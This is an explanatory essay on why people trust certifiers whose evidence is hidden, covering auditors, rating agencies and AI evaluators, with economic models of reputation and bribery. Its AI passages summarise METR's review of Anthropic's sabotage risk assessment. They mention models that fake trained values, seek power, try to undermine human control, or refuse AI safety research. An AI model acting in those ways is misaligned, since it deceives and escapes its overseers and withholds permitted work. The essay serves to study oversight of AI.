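# Certifier reputation as the basis for trusting attestations whose evidence is hidden

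## Attestations whose evidence the reader cannot see

An attestation is a published statement by an outside party that a claim about a product, a firm or a system is true. Auditors provide attestations for company accounts, rating agencies for bonds, and testing laboratories for electrical goods. The certifier is the outside party that examines the evidence and gives the attestation. The issuer is the party whose product or claim the certifier examines. A relying party is anyone who acts on the attestation without seeing the evidence, whether an investor, a customer, a regulator or a member of the public.

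Economists study the subject as certification. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) surveys their work, citing studies of hospitals, fertility clinics, drinking water and bond ratings. Lawyers tend to speak of gatekeepers. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) traces that term to capital markets, where investors know too little about the firms seeking their money and rely on intermediaries who know more. Langenbucher treats the auditor as the paradigm case but notes that scholars have extended the term to investment banks, securities lawyers and even independent board members. "Certifier" is narrower and covers only those who examine something and publish an opinion on it.

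Certifiers are useful partly because one examiner can do once what thousands of investors would otherwise each have to do. Trust would be a minor problem if any doubter could pay to repeat the work, but often no outsider is allowed to. Many attestations rest mostly on hidden evidence, meaning the tests, documents and reasoning behind them that the relying party is not allowed to inspect.

In an audit of a company's accounts, for example, the auditor's staff count stock, write to banks to confirm balances, check a sample of invoices and question managers about their estimates. They record this work in papers that the audit firm keeps private. Shareholders receive an opinion, largely in standard wording, that mainly states that the accounts are fair in all material respects.

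A credit rating is even shorter. Analysts at a rating agency study a borrower, often using forecasts and plans that the borrower has shown to nobody else, and a committee chooses a grade. On the best-known scale, the top grade is AAA. The agency publishes the grade, a rationale and its general method, but not the confidential forecasts or the committee's discussion.

AI developers have lately begun to seek something similar. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the Berkeley nonprofit METR reviewed a document in which the developer Anthropic assessed the danger that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might act against human interests. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it objected to parts of the reasoning. Its staff had read five passages that Anthropic cut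 from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR acted here as an AI evaluator, a certifier that tests AI models or reviews a developer's claims about them. The definition of third-party evaluation used by the security think tank RUSI (2026) requires the evaluator to be a separate organisation from the model's developer.

In each of these cases, the relying party has only the opinion, the certifier's name and any record of the certifier's earlier opinions. After that, it can only wait to see whether the company fails, the bond defaults or the model does harm. Certifiers also take outcomes into account. METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

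### Why the evidence stays hidden

The oldest reason for hiding evidence is to protect trade secrets. An auditor's working papers may show what a company earns on each product and which customers are behind on their payments, and competitors would pay for both. For AI developers, the equivalent is knowledge of how to train a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information, and adds that other information could help malicious actors. Anthropic may also withhold customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

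Anthropic justified four of the five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report by intellectual property and one by public safety. METR, which had read the cut passages, found these labels mostly apt. It noted that one of the four passages labeled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the fifth cut should have been labeled "operational security" as well as "public safety". It also thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little downside.

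With AI, evidence may also be hidden because disclosing it might increase the danger that the certifier was asked to assess, a reason with no real counterpart in accounting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that an account of what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

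Both of McCandlish's reasons may be sound, but both favor redaction, and only someone who has read the redacted passages can tell how much of the text protects the public and how much protects Anthropic's lead. The relying party therefore has to trust the certifier about whether the redactions are justified, as well as about the risk.

Certifiers also have to be discreet to get access to evidence. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, which staff use even among colleagues who know which model it is. Its internal guidance warns employees that even confirming they do *not* have access to something is a leak, because it lets a listener rule things out. Staff also must not make sweeping remarks about a developer based on non-public information. These rules are sensible for an organisation that several competing developers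 let in, but they mean that a reader can infer very little from METR's silence about a company.

### Stated facts and private conclusions

Hidden evidence is a bigger problem for some attestations than for others. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, drew two distinctions in a 2026 post on outside risk assessment that help show which ones.

Shlegeris separates generating facts from analysing evidence. An outside team generates new facts when it tries to break into a developer's computers or tests a model on a set of dangerous tasks. A team that reads a developer's risk report and judges whether the argument holds is analysing evidence, most of which the developer supplied. He thinks the two jobs need different skills and sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. He also expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts that matter in the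 most dangerous period, with the companies reporting the rest. Financial auditors, though, do both jobs when they count the stock and judge whether the company has set aside enough for bad debts.

His other distinction is between stating a fact that readers must take on trust and publishing only a verdict while withholding the facts behind it. Shlegeris paraphrases such a verdict as "based on private facts, things look ok". He calls this second practice evidence-laundering, though he says he doesn't mean the term as a criticism and will probably change it. A report counts as evidence-laundering if its conclusion relies on facts it does not state. Those facts may be the developer's secrets or the assessor's own, as when an evaluator publishes a model's score on a test whose questions it keeps private. Four of the activities he classifies show how the distinctions combine. AI Lab Watch, in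 the last row, grades developers on public information.

| Activity | Main task | Relies on the developer's secrets | Relies on the assessor's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Generating facts | No | Yes |
| Attempts to break into a developer's systems, made at its request | Generating facts | Yes | No |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Analysing evidence | Yes | No |
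| AI Lab Watch | Analysing evidence | No | No |

A single certifier can do both things in one document, as METR did in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for any that rewarded power-seeking. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and METR disclosed this, adding that Anthropic's staff had then given those tasks a basic check by hand. Readers have to take these facts on trust, but they can then decide for themselves whether a 4% gap is worrying.

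Elsewhere in the review, METR considered the finding that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse work on AI safety research. METR at first objected that Anthropic needed to look further into the cause, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic gave it information about the cause. Readers do not know what the cause was or why it reassured METR.

Readers must take much more on trust to accept that the objection deserved withdrawal than to accept the 4% figure. To accept the figure, they have to believe that Anthropic told METR the truth and that METR passed it on. To accept the withdrawal, they also have to believe that METR heard everything relevant, understood it, weighed it properly, and has roughly their own idea of what counts as a good enough explanation. A certifier would also risk more by inventing a figure like the 4% than by falsely saying "we were satisfied". It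 would know that a former employee with one document could show the figure was false, while hardly any document could show that it had not been satisfied.

### Honesty and competence

If the relying party cannot check the evidence, it must judge from the certifier's reputation whether the certifier is both honest and competent. Honesty means that the certifier reports what it found and what it believes, and competence means that it looked in the right places and drew the right inference. A false opinion can result from a lack of either, and someone who sees only the opinion cannot tell which was lacking.

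The people who commission such work recognise that evaluators need both expertise and independence. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to have the values its training is meant to instil. It lists independence as a separate requirement, which includes holding no equity in the company. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, also counts independence of method and additional expertise as separate benefits of outside assessment.

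The difference between trusting a certifier's honesty and trusting its judgement is clearest where the science is young. A second auditor who read the first one's working papers could apply accounting standards and would usually reach a similar conclusion. AI evaluators have no comparable standards for the largest risks. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. She works on METR's investigations, so her argument applies to her own work, though she was writing in her own name. She argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but as far as possible should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Outside scientists should instead get the evidence and form their own view. She adds that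 publishing the evidence is also how outsiders can learn which evaluators are good.

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic draws on redacted evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several readings, team members disagreed, and METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Even a reader who is certain of METR's honesty cannot tell whether its estimate is right.

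A reputation for honesty is therefore weak evidence of competence, and vice versa. Incentives also affect the two differently, because a certifier worried about its reputation can simply decide not to lie. The same worry can make it work harder, but effort isn't enough when the method it needs hasn't been invented.

### Other supports, and who pays

Relying parties rarely have to depend on reputation alone. They can sometimes inspect part of the evidence themselves, or send someone they trust. They can sue a certifier whose false opinion cost them money. A public authority can also license certifiers, examine their files and punish careless work. The evidence remains hidden from the public during a lawsuit or an official inspection, but the certifier knows that a judge or an inspector may read it.

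Legal scholars disagree about how much these supports should add. Langenbucher finds that they broadly agree that reputation is one important discipline on gatekeepers, but agree much less about liability. One camp takes auditors as its model and would hold certifiers liable only for negligence, relying on public oversight for the rest. The other points to the rating agencies' failure in 2008 and wants strict liability, under which a certifier pays for a wrong opinion even if it took care, perhaps up to a cap. Langenbucher thinks strict liability is a poor fit for certifiers of AI. She would rather have them accredited and subject to rules on independence, like the EU's notified bodies, which member states authorise to assess products before sale. She also expects few AI audits to be legally required and most to be sought because the market expects them.

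A certifier's incentives depend partly on who pays it. Under issuer-pays, the party being certified chooses and pays its certifier. Borrowers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and companies pay their auditors, even where shareholders formally make the appointment. Once an opinion is public, anyone can use it for free, so the people who rely on it have little reason to pay, whereas the issuer gains directly from being believed. The drawback is that the certifier's income comes from the party it may have to disappoint. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed.

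Not all AI evaluators fit this pattern. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that gave it access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. A developer that pays an evaluator no fee can still decide whether to give it access.

The traditional answer to the worry that clients pay their own certifiers is that a certifier has less to gain from any one client's misconduct than the client does, and more to lose, because its other clients are paying for its reputation. Critics reply that a certifier's mistakes often go unnoticed in the market, and that one client's fees can grow large enough to outweigh the fees from all the others. Each argument holds in some trades and not in others, so whether a certifier's reputation can replace inspection depends on the conditions in its trade.

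## When the fear of losing future business keeps a certifier honest

The idea that reputation can substitute for inspection comes from a theory about ordinary sellers. Buyers often cannot judge a product until they have paid for it, so a seller who promises high quality can save money by delivering something worse. Economists had long thought that the hope of repeat business would prevent this. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) found that the threat of losing customers prevents such cheating only if the seller earns more from those customers than it costs to serve them.

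Klein and Leffler's model makes assumptions that favor reputation. Buyers tell one another everything at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them from the next period on. No court enforces promises, and managers care only about wealth. If competition pushes the price of the high-quality product down to the cost of making it, an honest firm earns nothing above its costs, so its future customers are worth nothing to it. It can do better by cheating, taking one period's extra profit and moving to another trade. Buyers who understand this will not pay for high quality, so nobody supplies it.

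Honesty therefore requires a price above cost. The firm's future profits, discounted to their value today, must exceed what it could gain by cheating once. At an interest rate of 5% per period, they do if one period of cheating brings in less than 21 times the profit from one period of honest trade. Klein and Leffler compare buyers' extra payment to "protection money". A certifier's equivalent is its reputational rent, the future profit it earns only as long as people trust it.

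Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculated how large the premium must be. The price has to cover the cost of good work plus *r* times the money that bad work would save, where *r* is the interest rate per period. If an honest audit costs 100, a sham audit costs 20, and the interest rate is 10% a year, the fee must be at least 108. At that fee, an honest auditor makes 8 a year indefinitely, which is worth 88 today, the same amount a cheat makes once.

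Shapiro also considered buyers who do not always learn the true quality. If they fail to learn it with probability γ in each period, *r* in the formula becomes *r*/(1−γ), so honesty requires a higher fee. In the example, the fee rises from 108 to 132 when γ is 0.75.

A newcomer cannot simply undercut this price, because buyers would expect a cheaper seller to cheat. In Shapiro's model, newcomers sell good work at the price of bad work until they have proved themselves, and the later premium repays that early loss. In Klein and Leffler's model, firms spend money on signs, advertising and other things that become worthless if customers leave. A trusted firm may therefore earn high profits now without its lifetime profits being unusually high.

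The argument fails if everyone knows when the firm will close. In its last period it has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat, and buyers will refuse to pay for quality. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that reputation can still work if buyers know that the firm will close but not when.

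### A certifier that can take bribes

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) applies this reasoning to certifiers. A certifier is captured when it gives a favourable opinion in return for money, business or access. Strausz models capture as a bribe.

In each period a new producer arrives with one item to sell. The item's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and equals the item's worth to a buyer. The producer knows the quality, but buyers learn it only after using the item. Without a certifier, buyers pay the average, 0.5, for every item, so producers of above-average items get less than their items are worth.

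A certifier now enters the market, charging a fee *p* and spending *c* on each inspection, which always reveals the true quality. If the certifier is honest, a certified item sells for what it is worth, and only producers whose quality is above 2*p* buy a certificate. With a fee of 0.25, the cutoff is 0.5. Uncertified items then range from 0 to 0.5, so buyers pay 0.25 for them, and a producer at exactly 0.5 nets 0.25 with or without a certificate. The chance that a producer buys a certificate is therefore 1−2*p*, and the certifier's expected profit per period is (1−2*p*)(*p*−*c*).

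Before inspecting anything, the certifier can also offer to certify the item as perfect in return for a bribe. A producer with a poor item would otherwise sell it uncertified for *p*. With the false certificate, the item sells for 1, so the producer will pay up to 1−*p*. Producers with good items can refuse and insist on an honest inspection.

A bribe may be worth less to the certifier than it costs the producer. Strausz uses λ for the value to the certifier of each unit paid, which is 1 for cash and less for indirect favours such as extra contracts. A captured certifier also saves the cost of inspecting, and sometimes that is the main attraction. In January 2002 the German government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle after a laboratory had performed 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Strausz attributes that scandal mainly to the laboratory's wish to cut costs.

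Buyers who paid 1 for a poor item discover the fraud as soon as they use it. From then on they treat the certifier's certificates as worthless, and it never earns another fee. The certifier must therefore compare a bribe worth λ(1−*p*) today with all its future honest profit. How much that future is worth depends on δ, the value today of one unit of income next period. A certifier with δ = 0.9 values next period's income at 90% of today's. The whole stream of future profit is worth δ/(1−δ) times the profit of a single period. Requiring this to be at least as large as the bribe, and rearranging, gives Strausz's condition for honesty:

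δ ≥ λ(1−*p*) / [λ(1−*p*) + (1−2*p*)(*p*−*c*)]

The table works this out for cash bribes (λ = 1) and free inspections (*c* = 0).

| Fee *p* | Largest bribe, 1−*p* | Expected honest profit per period | Lowest δ that keeps the certifier honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.080 | 0.918 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.857 |
| 0.293 | 0.707 | 0.121 | 0.854 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.882 |

A monopolist unconcerned about its credibility would charge 0.25, the most profitable fee. Honesty is easiest to sustain at about 0.293, because raising the fee slightly above 0.25 barely reduces profit but noticeably reduces the bribe a producer will pay for a false certificate. In the rows for 0.10 and 0.40, expected profit is the same, but the bribe is smaller at the higher fee. When certificates are expensive, some fairly good items go uncertified, which raises the price of uncertified goods. A producer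 with a poor item then loses less by going without a certificate, so it will pay less for a false one.

At δ = 0.9, the certifier is honest for any fee between about 0.13 and 0.42. At a fee of 0.25, its future profit is worth 1.125, which is more than the bribe of 0.75. If it cuts the fee to 0.10, its future profit falls to 0.72 and the bribe rises to 0.90. The lower fee makes its certificates worthless to the customers it seemed to help, since buyers who can do this calculation will stop believing them at once.

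The volume of work matters as much as the fee. Suppose a certifier values next year's income at 95% of this year's and sees one producer a year. It passes the test with a fee of either 0.10 or 0.25. If producers come only every two years, δ per period falls to about 0.90, and the certifier no longer passes with a fee of 0.10. With a fee of 0.25, it still passes if producers come every three years, but not every four.

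### High fees and few certifiers

Strausz concludes that honest certification has economies of scale even if the inspection itself has none. A certifier that expects all the future work has more to lose than one that expects part of it, so it can stay honest at a lower fee. If two certifiers each expect half the work in the earlier case of δ = 0.9 and a fee of 0.25, each one's future business is worth about 0.56, which is less than the bribe of 0.75. Changing the fee would not make them honest, because two equal rivals need a δ of at least 0.921 even at the best fee. A monopolist with the same costs and δ would be honest.

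When several certifiers compete on price in Strausz's model, they undercut one another until the fee reaches the lowest level at which any certifier could be honest. Only a certifier with the whole market can be honest at that fee, so one ends up certifying for everyone. Strausz notes that real certification markets tend to be concentrated.

The same logic explains why outside certifiers exist. Producers who stay in business for years could try to build their own reputations by stating the quality of their goods truthfully. But if ten producers take turns, each sells only once in ten periods, and Strausz's formula implies that a producer's own word is credible only if δ is at least 0.960. An outside certifier needs a δ of only 0.854, because it collects the future fees of all ten producers and can take a bribe from only one at a time.

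Strausz's view conflicts with the common hope that competition will discipline certifiers. *Contagious Deregulation*, a study of American auditors, offers some evidence for his argument. A reform deregulated smaller grants, which reduced the demand for audits. The affected auditors lost between 1.6 and 1.9 clients on average, and then issued fewer negative opinions on larger grants, which the reform had not deregulated. The paper's explanation is that auditors short of work used leniency to compete for clients. They had reason to be lenient because a negative opinion made a client 17.1% more likely to leave.

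But concentration has a drawback that Strausz's model leaves out. Barnett (2011), in *Intermediaries Revisited*, agrees that certifiers need a "rent cushion" to give them a reason to invest in accuracy. An established certifier has one because newcomers need years to build a name and users find it hard to switch. For the same reasons, users cannot credibly threaten to leave after every failure. Barnett expects a dominant certifier to let its standards slip to just above the point at which users would go elsewhere, check for themselves or leave the market, so he expects some failures even from the best-established certifiers.

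Strausz avoids this difficulty by assuming that buyers would rather go without a certificate than trust one from a certifier known to have cheated. That may be true of investors who can buy something else, but it is less plausible for a regulator whose rules refer to the certifier's opinions, or for a buyer with no other source of information. Users may also find it hardest to stop relying on a single large certifier, even though such a certifier has the most to lose if they do.

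Strausz also warns that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required American accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting, may make capture more likely, because it reduces the future profit that an honest auditor stands to lose. The Act's supporters wanted to make capture less likely, and Strausz's model allows for that effect too, since consulting contracts are a convenient way to pay a bribe and banning them lowers λ. If the ban halved both λ and the auditor's profit per period, the two effects would cancel. Strausz does not estimate which is larger.

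### When the truth may never come out

In Strausz's model, buyers always learn what an item is worth by using it. He acknowledges that this is a simplification and that imperfect detection calls for a more complicated theory. Someone who relies on a wrong audit or safety assessment may not see any sign of the error for years, if ever.

The following calculation, which is original to this reference, drops the assumption and considers a different temptation. Producers in Strausz's model come once and offer a bribe, but a company with continuing business can pressure its certifier just by threatening to go elsewhere.

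Suppose a client asks for an opinion that the certifier knows to be false, and will leave if it does not get it. The client accounts for a fraction *s* of the certifier's future income, which is its client share. If the certifier refuses, it keeps 1−*s* of that income. If it complies, it keeps everything unless someone finds out that the opinion was false and traces it to the certifier. Call the chance of that *q*, the exposure probability, and suppose that exposure costs the certifier all its business. Complying then leaves it with 1−*q* on average. A certifier that cares only about income refuses if 1−*s* is at least as large as 1−*q*, that is, if

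*s* ≤ *q*

With 100 equal clients, each client accounts for 1% of the certifier's business, and the certifier refuses as long as the chance of exposure is at least 1%. With five equal clients, the chance has to be at least 20%. If the chance is 10%, complying carries an expected loss of 10% for either certifier. The larger one refuses because refusing means a certain loss of only 1%, while the smaller one complies because it would lose 20%, even if the two have identical staff and principles.

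*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) makes the classic version of this argument. A client has some leverage over its auditor because the auditor would lose profits if the client left. But the auditor could also lose its profits from all its other clients if they learned that it had cheated, so those profits act as a kind of bond. DeAngelo concluded that an audit firm's size is a good proxy for its independence and the quality of its audits.

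The condition *s* ≤ *q* does not depend on the level of fees, because doubling every fee doubles both what the certifier would lose by refusing and what it would lose by being exposed. High fees do matter, consistent with Klein and Leffler, when the client also offers a bribe. The certifier will then refuse only if its total future income is at least the bribe divided by *q*−*s*. At a 10% chance of exposure, the certifier with 100 clients will refuse if its future income is more than about 11 times the bribe, and higher fees can raise its income to that level. The certifier with five clients will comply at any level of fees. Strausz's condition is the special case in which *s* is 0, because each producer comes only once, and *q* is 1.

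Fear of losing business deters a certifier less if it keeps some clients after exposure or if exposure comes late. If it loses only half its business, the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest doubles, to 2% for the certifier with 100 clients and 40% for the one with five. If exposure comes five years after the opinion, and the certifier values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the required chance for the certifier with five clients rises from 20% to 34%.

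Nobody can measure *q* directly, because some false opinions are never discovered. As a rough reference point, Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases (17%) in which a company had misstated its accounts. If *q* equaled that figure, a certifier with six equal clients would refuse and one with five would comply.

It is a poor estimate in several ways. The 533 cases had all been discovered, so the chance of a charge across all misstatements must be lower. Many of the auditors had probably been deceived, and the SEC may catch a larger share of those who took part. Being charged is also much less severe than losing every client. Kedia and colleagues found that the SEC was significantly less likely to charge the largest audit firms, which is more awkward for DeAngelo's argument. They note that this may only reflect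 better audits. If it reflects reluctance to pursue big firms, then size reduces *q* as well as *s*, and some of the advantage of size disappears.

It also matters whose income is at stake. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, calculated that each Big Five accounting firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of the total sales of the companies the firm audited, a rough guide to the client's share of fees. But local offices negotiate with clients and sign the reports, and within an office the average client made up around 8% by the same measure. Losing one large client could lead to job cuts in the office and lower pay for the partners. An Australian auditing standard of the time suggested that no client should provide more than 15% of an office's fees.

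Reynolds and Francis then tested whether offices went easy on the clients they depended on. From 6,747 American companies with Big Five auditors in 1996, they selected the 2,439 that had made a loss or whose operations used more cash than they brought in. The auditor of each had to decide whether to publish a warning that the company might not survive another year. Companies dread such warnings, and auditors who give them lose clients more often. After allowing for financial health and absolute size, an office's larger clients received more warnings, not the smaller number expected if dependence made auditors lenient.

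Reynolds and Francis favour the explanation that a big client also puts the auditor at greater risk, because its failure attracts more attention and larger lawsuits. They calculate that a claim for a 10% fall in the market value of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. In the terms used here, *q* rises with *s*, and so does the damage from exposure. Francis sent the paper to the SEC as evidence that dependence on fees does not make auditors lenient, but it shows this only for the average office. A handful of offices could have given in to their most important client without changing the result, and one such case can ruin a firm.

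Each client's share of an AI evaluator's income is bound to be large, because few developers build frontier models. The calculation also applies to evaluators that charge nothing if it uses access instead of income, with each developer's client share being its share of the models the evaluator can test.

### Conscience, courts, staff and other clients

The calculation describes a certifier that would sell a false opinion whenever that was profitable. Many people would refuse even if it lost them money, because they think it wrong or because their profession has taught them to. Klein and Leffler deliberately excluded this motive to find out what the market could achieve without it. A certifier that fails the test *s* ≤ *q* may still be honest, but outsiders would have to rely on its character, which is much harder to judge than its list of clients.

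The law can make exposure cost a certifier more than its future business. If the certifier would also have to pay damages equal to all its future income, half as high a chance of exposure is enough to make it refuse, so the certifier with five clients needs only a 10% chance. Auditors seem to fear lawsuits. The University of Kansas's *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020) describes research on reports by the US board that inspects auditors' work. Reports that found deficiencies led to more lawsuits against the auditor once an event such as a client's bankruptcy had given someone grounds to sue. Lundstrom, one of the researchers, called auditors' aversion to litigation an important reason for them to do good work.

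Staff also affect both sides of the comparison. A false opinion usually requires the people who did the examination to stay silent. Some may resign, and the certifier then loses skilled people even if the public never hears why. Any of them could also reveal later what happened, so a certifier that must involve many people in a false opinion faces a higher *q* than one in which a single partner can sign.

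Of the omissions, the effect on other clients is the least certain. The calculation assumes that a refusal loses the certifier one client and leaves the rest indifferent. But a company with sound accounts may prefer a strict auditor, because investors will give its opinion more weight. In an essay, Erinc and Angela Pettinicchio found that clients tended to prefer auditors who did better in official inspections. If that preference is strong, an auditor that refuses one client may attract others, and refusing costs less than *s*.

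Other evidence suggests it can be more than *s*. Quartz's *Accounting firms lose work when they hold clients accountable* reports on a study by Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe of 358 American audit firms over 13 years. Auditors must disclose serious weaknesses in their clients' internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent error and fraud. An auditor's growth in clients dropped by 2.2% on average for each weakness it disclosed. Revenue at these firms also grew 8% less than at competitors that disclosed none.

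The two findings are compatible, because companies may want a careful auditor but still avoid one known for criticising its clients in public. If a certifier has 100 equal clients and refusing one drives away ten others as well, the refusal costs it 11% of future income instead of 1%. At a 10% chance of exposure, that loss is enough to make the certifier comply with the client's request.

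## How a wrong opinion comes to light, and how slowly

A certifier that cares only about income will refuse to give a client a false opinion if the client's share of that income is no larger than the exposure probability, *q*. So far *q* has been a single number, but a certifier loses nothing from a wrong opinion unless several things happen. Whatever it approved has to fail, and someone outside has to see the failure. The failure has to contradict what the certifier wrote, and people have to blame the certifier rather than bad luck or an issuer who lied. Finally, its clients have to care enough to leave.

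The first four steps determine *q*, and the last determines how much business the certifier loses if exposed. If each of the four has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, *q* is 41%. If one of those chances drops to 10%, *q* falls to 5%.

### From a wrong opinion to a lost client

Many wrong opinions are never tested. A company that has overstated its profits may recover before anyone notices, and a badly protected computer system may never be attacked. The problem is worst for rare harms. Suppose a certifier puts the yearly chance of an accident at 0.1% when careful work would have shown 1%. The estimate is too low by a factor of ten, but there will still be no accident in 99 years out of 100. Someone with access to the certifier's file might find the mistake in an afternoon, but anyone without access would have to wait for an accident.

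When something fails, the issuer is often the first to know. Bondholders notice a missed payment because their money doesn't arrive. But if a thief copies a company's customer records, or an AI system misbehaves inside the company that built it, outsiders may hear of it only if the company tells them. The company has little desire to, especially if it has just obtained a favourable opinion.

Vague wording can protect the certifier even after a public failure. In *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, Hunt (2009) describes how rating agencies present ratings mainly as a ranking, in which bonds with higher grades should default less often than bonds with lower ones. Standard & Poor's wrote that it attaches no "quantified estimate of default probability" to any grade. If one in ten AAA bonds defaulted, and one in five bonds of the next grade, the ranking would still be correct.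 The agencies avoid numbers because defaults in every grade rise and fall with the economy. Hunt notes that they also tell investors that highly rated bonds rarely default, perhaps because a ranking alone would be hard to sell.

METR's opinion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" is similarly hard to refute, because it is consistent with both a catastrophe and years without one. METR may have had good reason not to give a number, since there is no settled way to calculate one. But once a certifier has given enough numerical estimates, readers can score it by checking, for example, whether about 5% of the things it gave a 5% chance of failing did fail.

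Even a clear contradiction may not be the certifier's fault. Hunt cites Fabian Dittrich's point that investors can monitor the average quality of ratings but not the quality of any single one, because a rating is a statement about probability. Others have argued that defaults on highly rated products are too rare to show whether the agencies did poor work or had bad luck. Hunt answers that this view is incompatible with the belief that reputation keeps ratings accurate, because no certifier can earn a reputation for good work if customers can never tell good work from bad.

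A certifier can also say that the issuer deceived it, and may well be right. An auditor's own files would show whether it overlooked a warning, but outsiders usually need a lawsuit or an official inspection to see them. Keeping this evidence hidden protects a careless certifier, but it also prevents a careful one from clearing its name.

When the issuer pays the certifier, a wrong opinion misleads relying parties, but the issuer decides whether to leave. An issuer that wants an easy approval has no reason of its own to object to a lax certifier. It will leave only when relying parties stop accepting the certifier's opinions, which they can do only if they know about the failure and can insist on something better.

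### How many clean approvals make a record

Even if every failure were public, readers would learn slowly. The following arithmetic uses invented failure rates to show how slowly. Suppose that a careful certifier's approvals fail visibly 1% of the time and a lax certifier's 3% of the time. A reader who has no idea which kind a certifier is starts with even odds. An approval has a 99% chance of holding up if the certifier is careful and a 97% chance if it is lax, so each one that holds up multiplies the odds that the certifier is careful by 99/97, or about 1.02. The reader reaches odds of 20 to 1 after *n* clean approvals in a row, where

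(0.99/0.97)ⁿ ≥ 20

The smallest *n* that satisfies this is 147. A certifier that gives 24 approvals a year needs about six years to reach that number, plus the time it takes to find out whether the last ones were right. In the next table, the lax certifier's approvals still fail three times as often as the careful one's, but both failure rates vary.

| Careful certifier's failure rate | Lax certifier's failure rate | Clean approvals needed for 20 to 1 | Years at 24 a year |
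|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 12 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 3% | 147 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1,495 | 62 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 14,976 | 624 |

When failures are rare, the number of clean approvals needed is roughly 3 divided by the gap between the two failure rates. Concealing failures has the same effect as making them rarer. If outsiders see only a third of the failures in the original example, the visible rates fall to 0.33% and 1%, and the reader needs 447 clean approvals, which take almost 19 years.

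Few certifiers would ever have a record of 147 approvals without a failure, because even a careful one has only a 23% chance of achieving it. A visible failure is three times as likely to come from a lax certifier as from a careful one, so it divides the odds that the certifier is careful by three, and it takes another 54 clean approvals to restore them. But a reader who had reached odds of 20 to 1 would still be at almost 7 to 1 after one failure, and would have little reason to stop trusting the certifier.

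In Strausz's model, buyers abandon a certifier after one false certificate because an honest inspection never makes a mistake. Where honest certifiers can err, sensible readers forgive some mistakes. A dishonest certifier with a good record can then sell a false opinion and blame the failure on bad luck.

The arithmetic also treats each approval as a separate test, which often overstates the evidence. Bonds approved in a boom tend to do well together, so a hundred clean ratings from those years may be little better evidence than a handful. Hunt suggests that investors may need about a full credit cycle, in which lending expands and then contracts, to find out how good an agency's ratings are.

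### Products with no record

A certifier's long record may also come from work unlike what it is now certifying. Hunt argues that reputation does little to stop an agency from giving low-quality ratings to a kind of security it has never rated before, because it has no record with that product to lose. His model leaves out the usual complaints about rating agencies by assuming that investors pay for the ratings, no rule requires anyone to use them, and everyone learns their true quality after one period.

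In Hunt's example, a good rating of the new product is worth $1,000 to an investor. A poor one does $500 of harm, because it steers the investor to something worse than they would have chosen alone. If investors think there is a 75% chance that the agency knows how to rate the product, a rating is worth $625 to them on average, so they will pay for it even though they know it may be bad.

An agency that knows it cannot rate a product well is still better off selling the rating. Once investors discover how bad its ratings are, they will pay less for its later ratings of that product, perhaps nothing, but the agency would have earned nothing from the product if it had stayed out.

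Hunt doubts that failure with a new product would do much damage to a rating agency's older business. Moody's had rated the bonds of Johnson & Johnson for almost a century, and he thinks an investor would hardly distrust those ratings after learning that Moody's could not rate complicated mortgage products. In the second quarter of 2008, Moody's revenue from rating structured finance, the business of turning pools of loans into securities, was 56% lower than a year earlier, while its revenue from investment-grade corporate bonds had grown. Some agencies might accept damage to the older business anyway, since structured finance brought in 54% of Moody's rating revenue in 2006.

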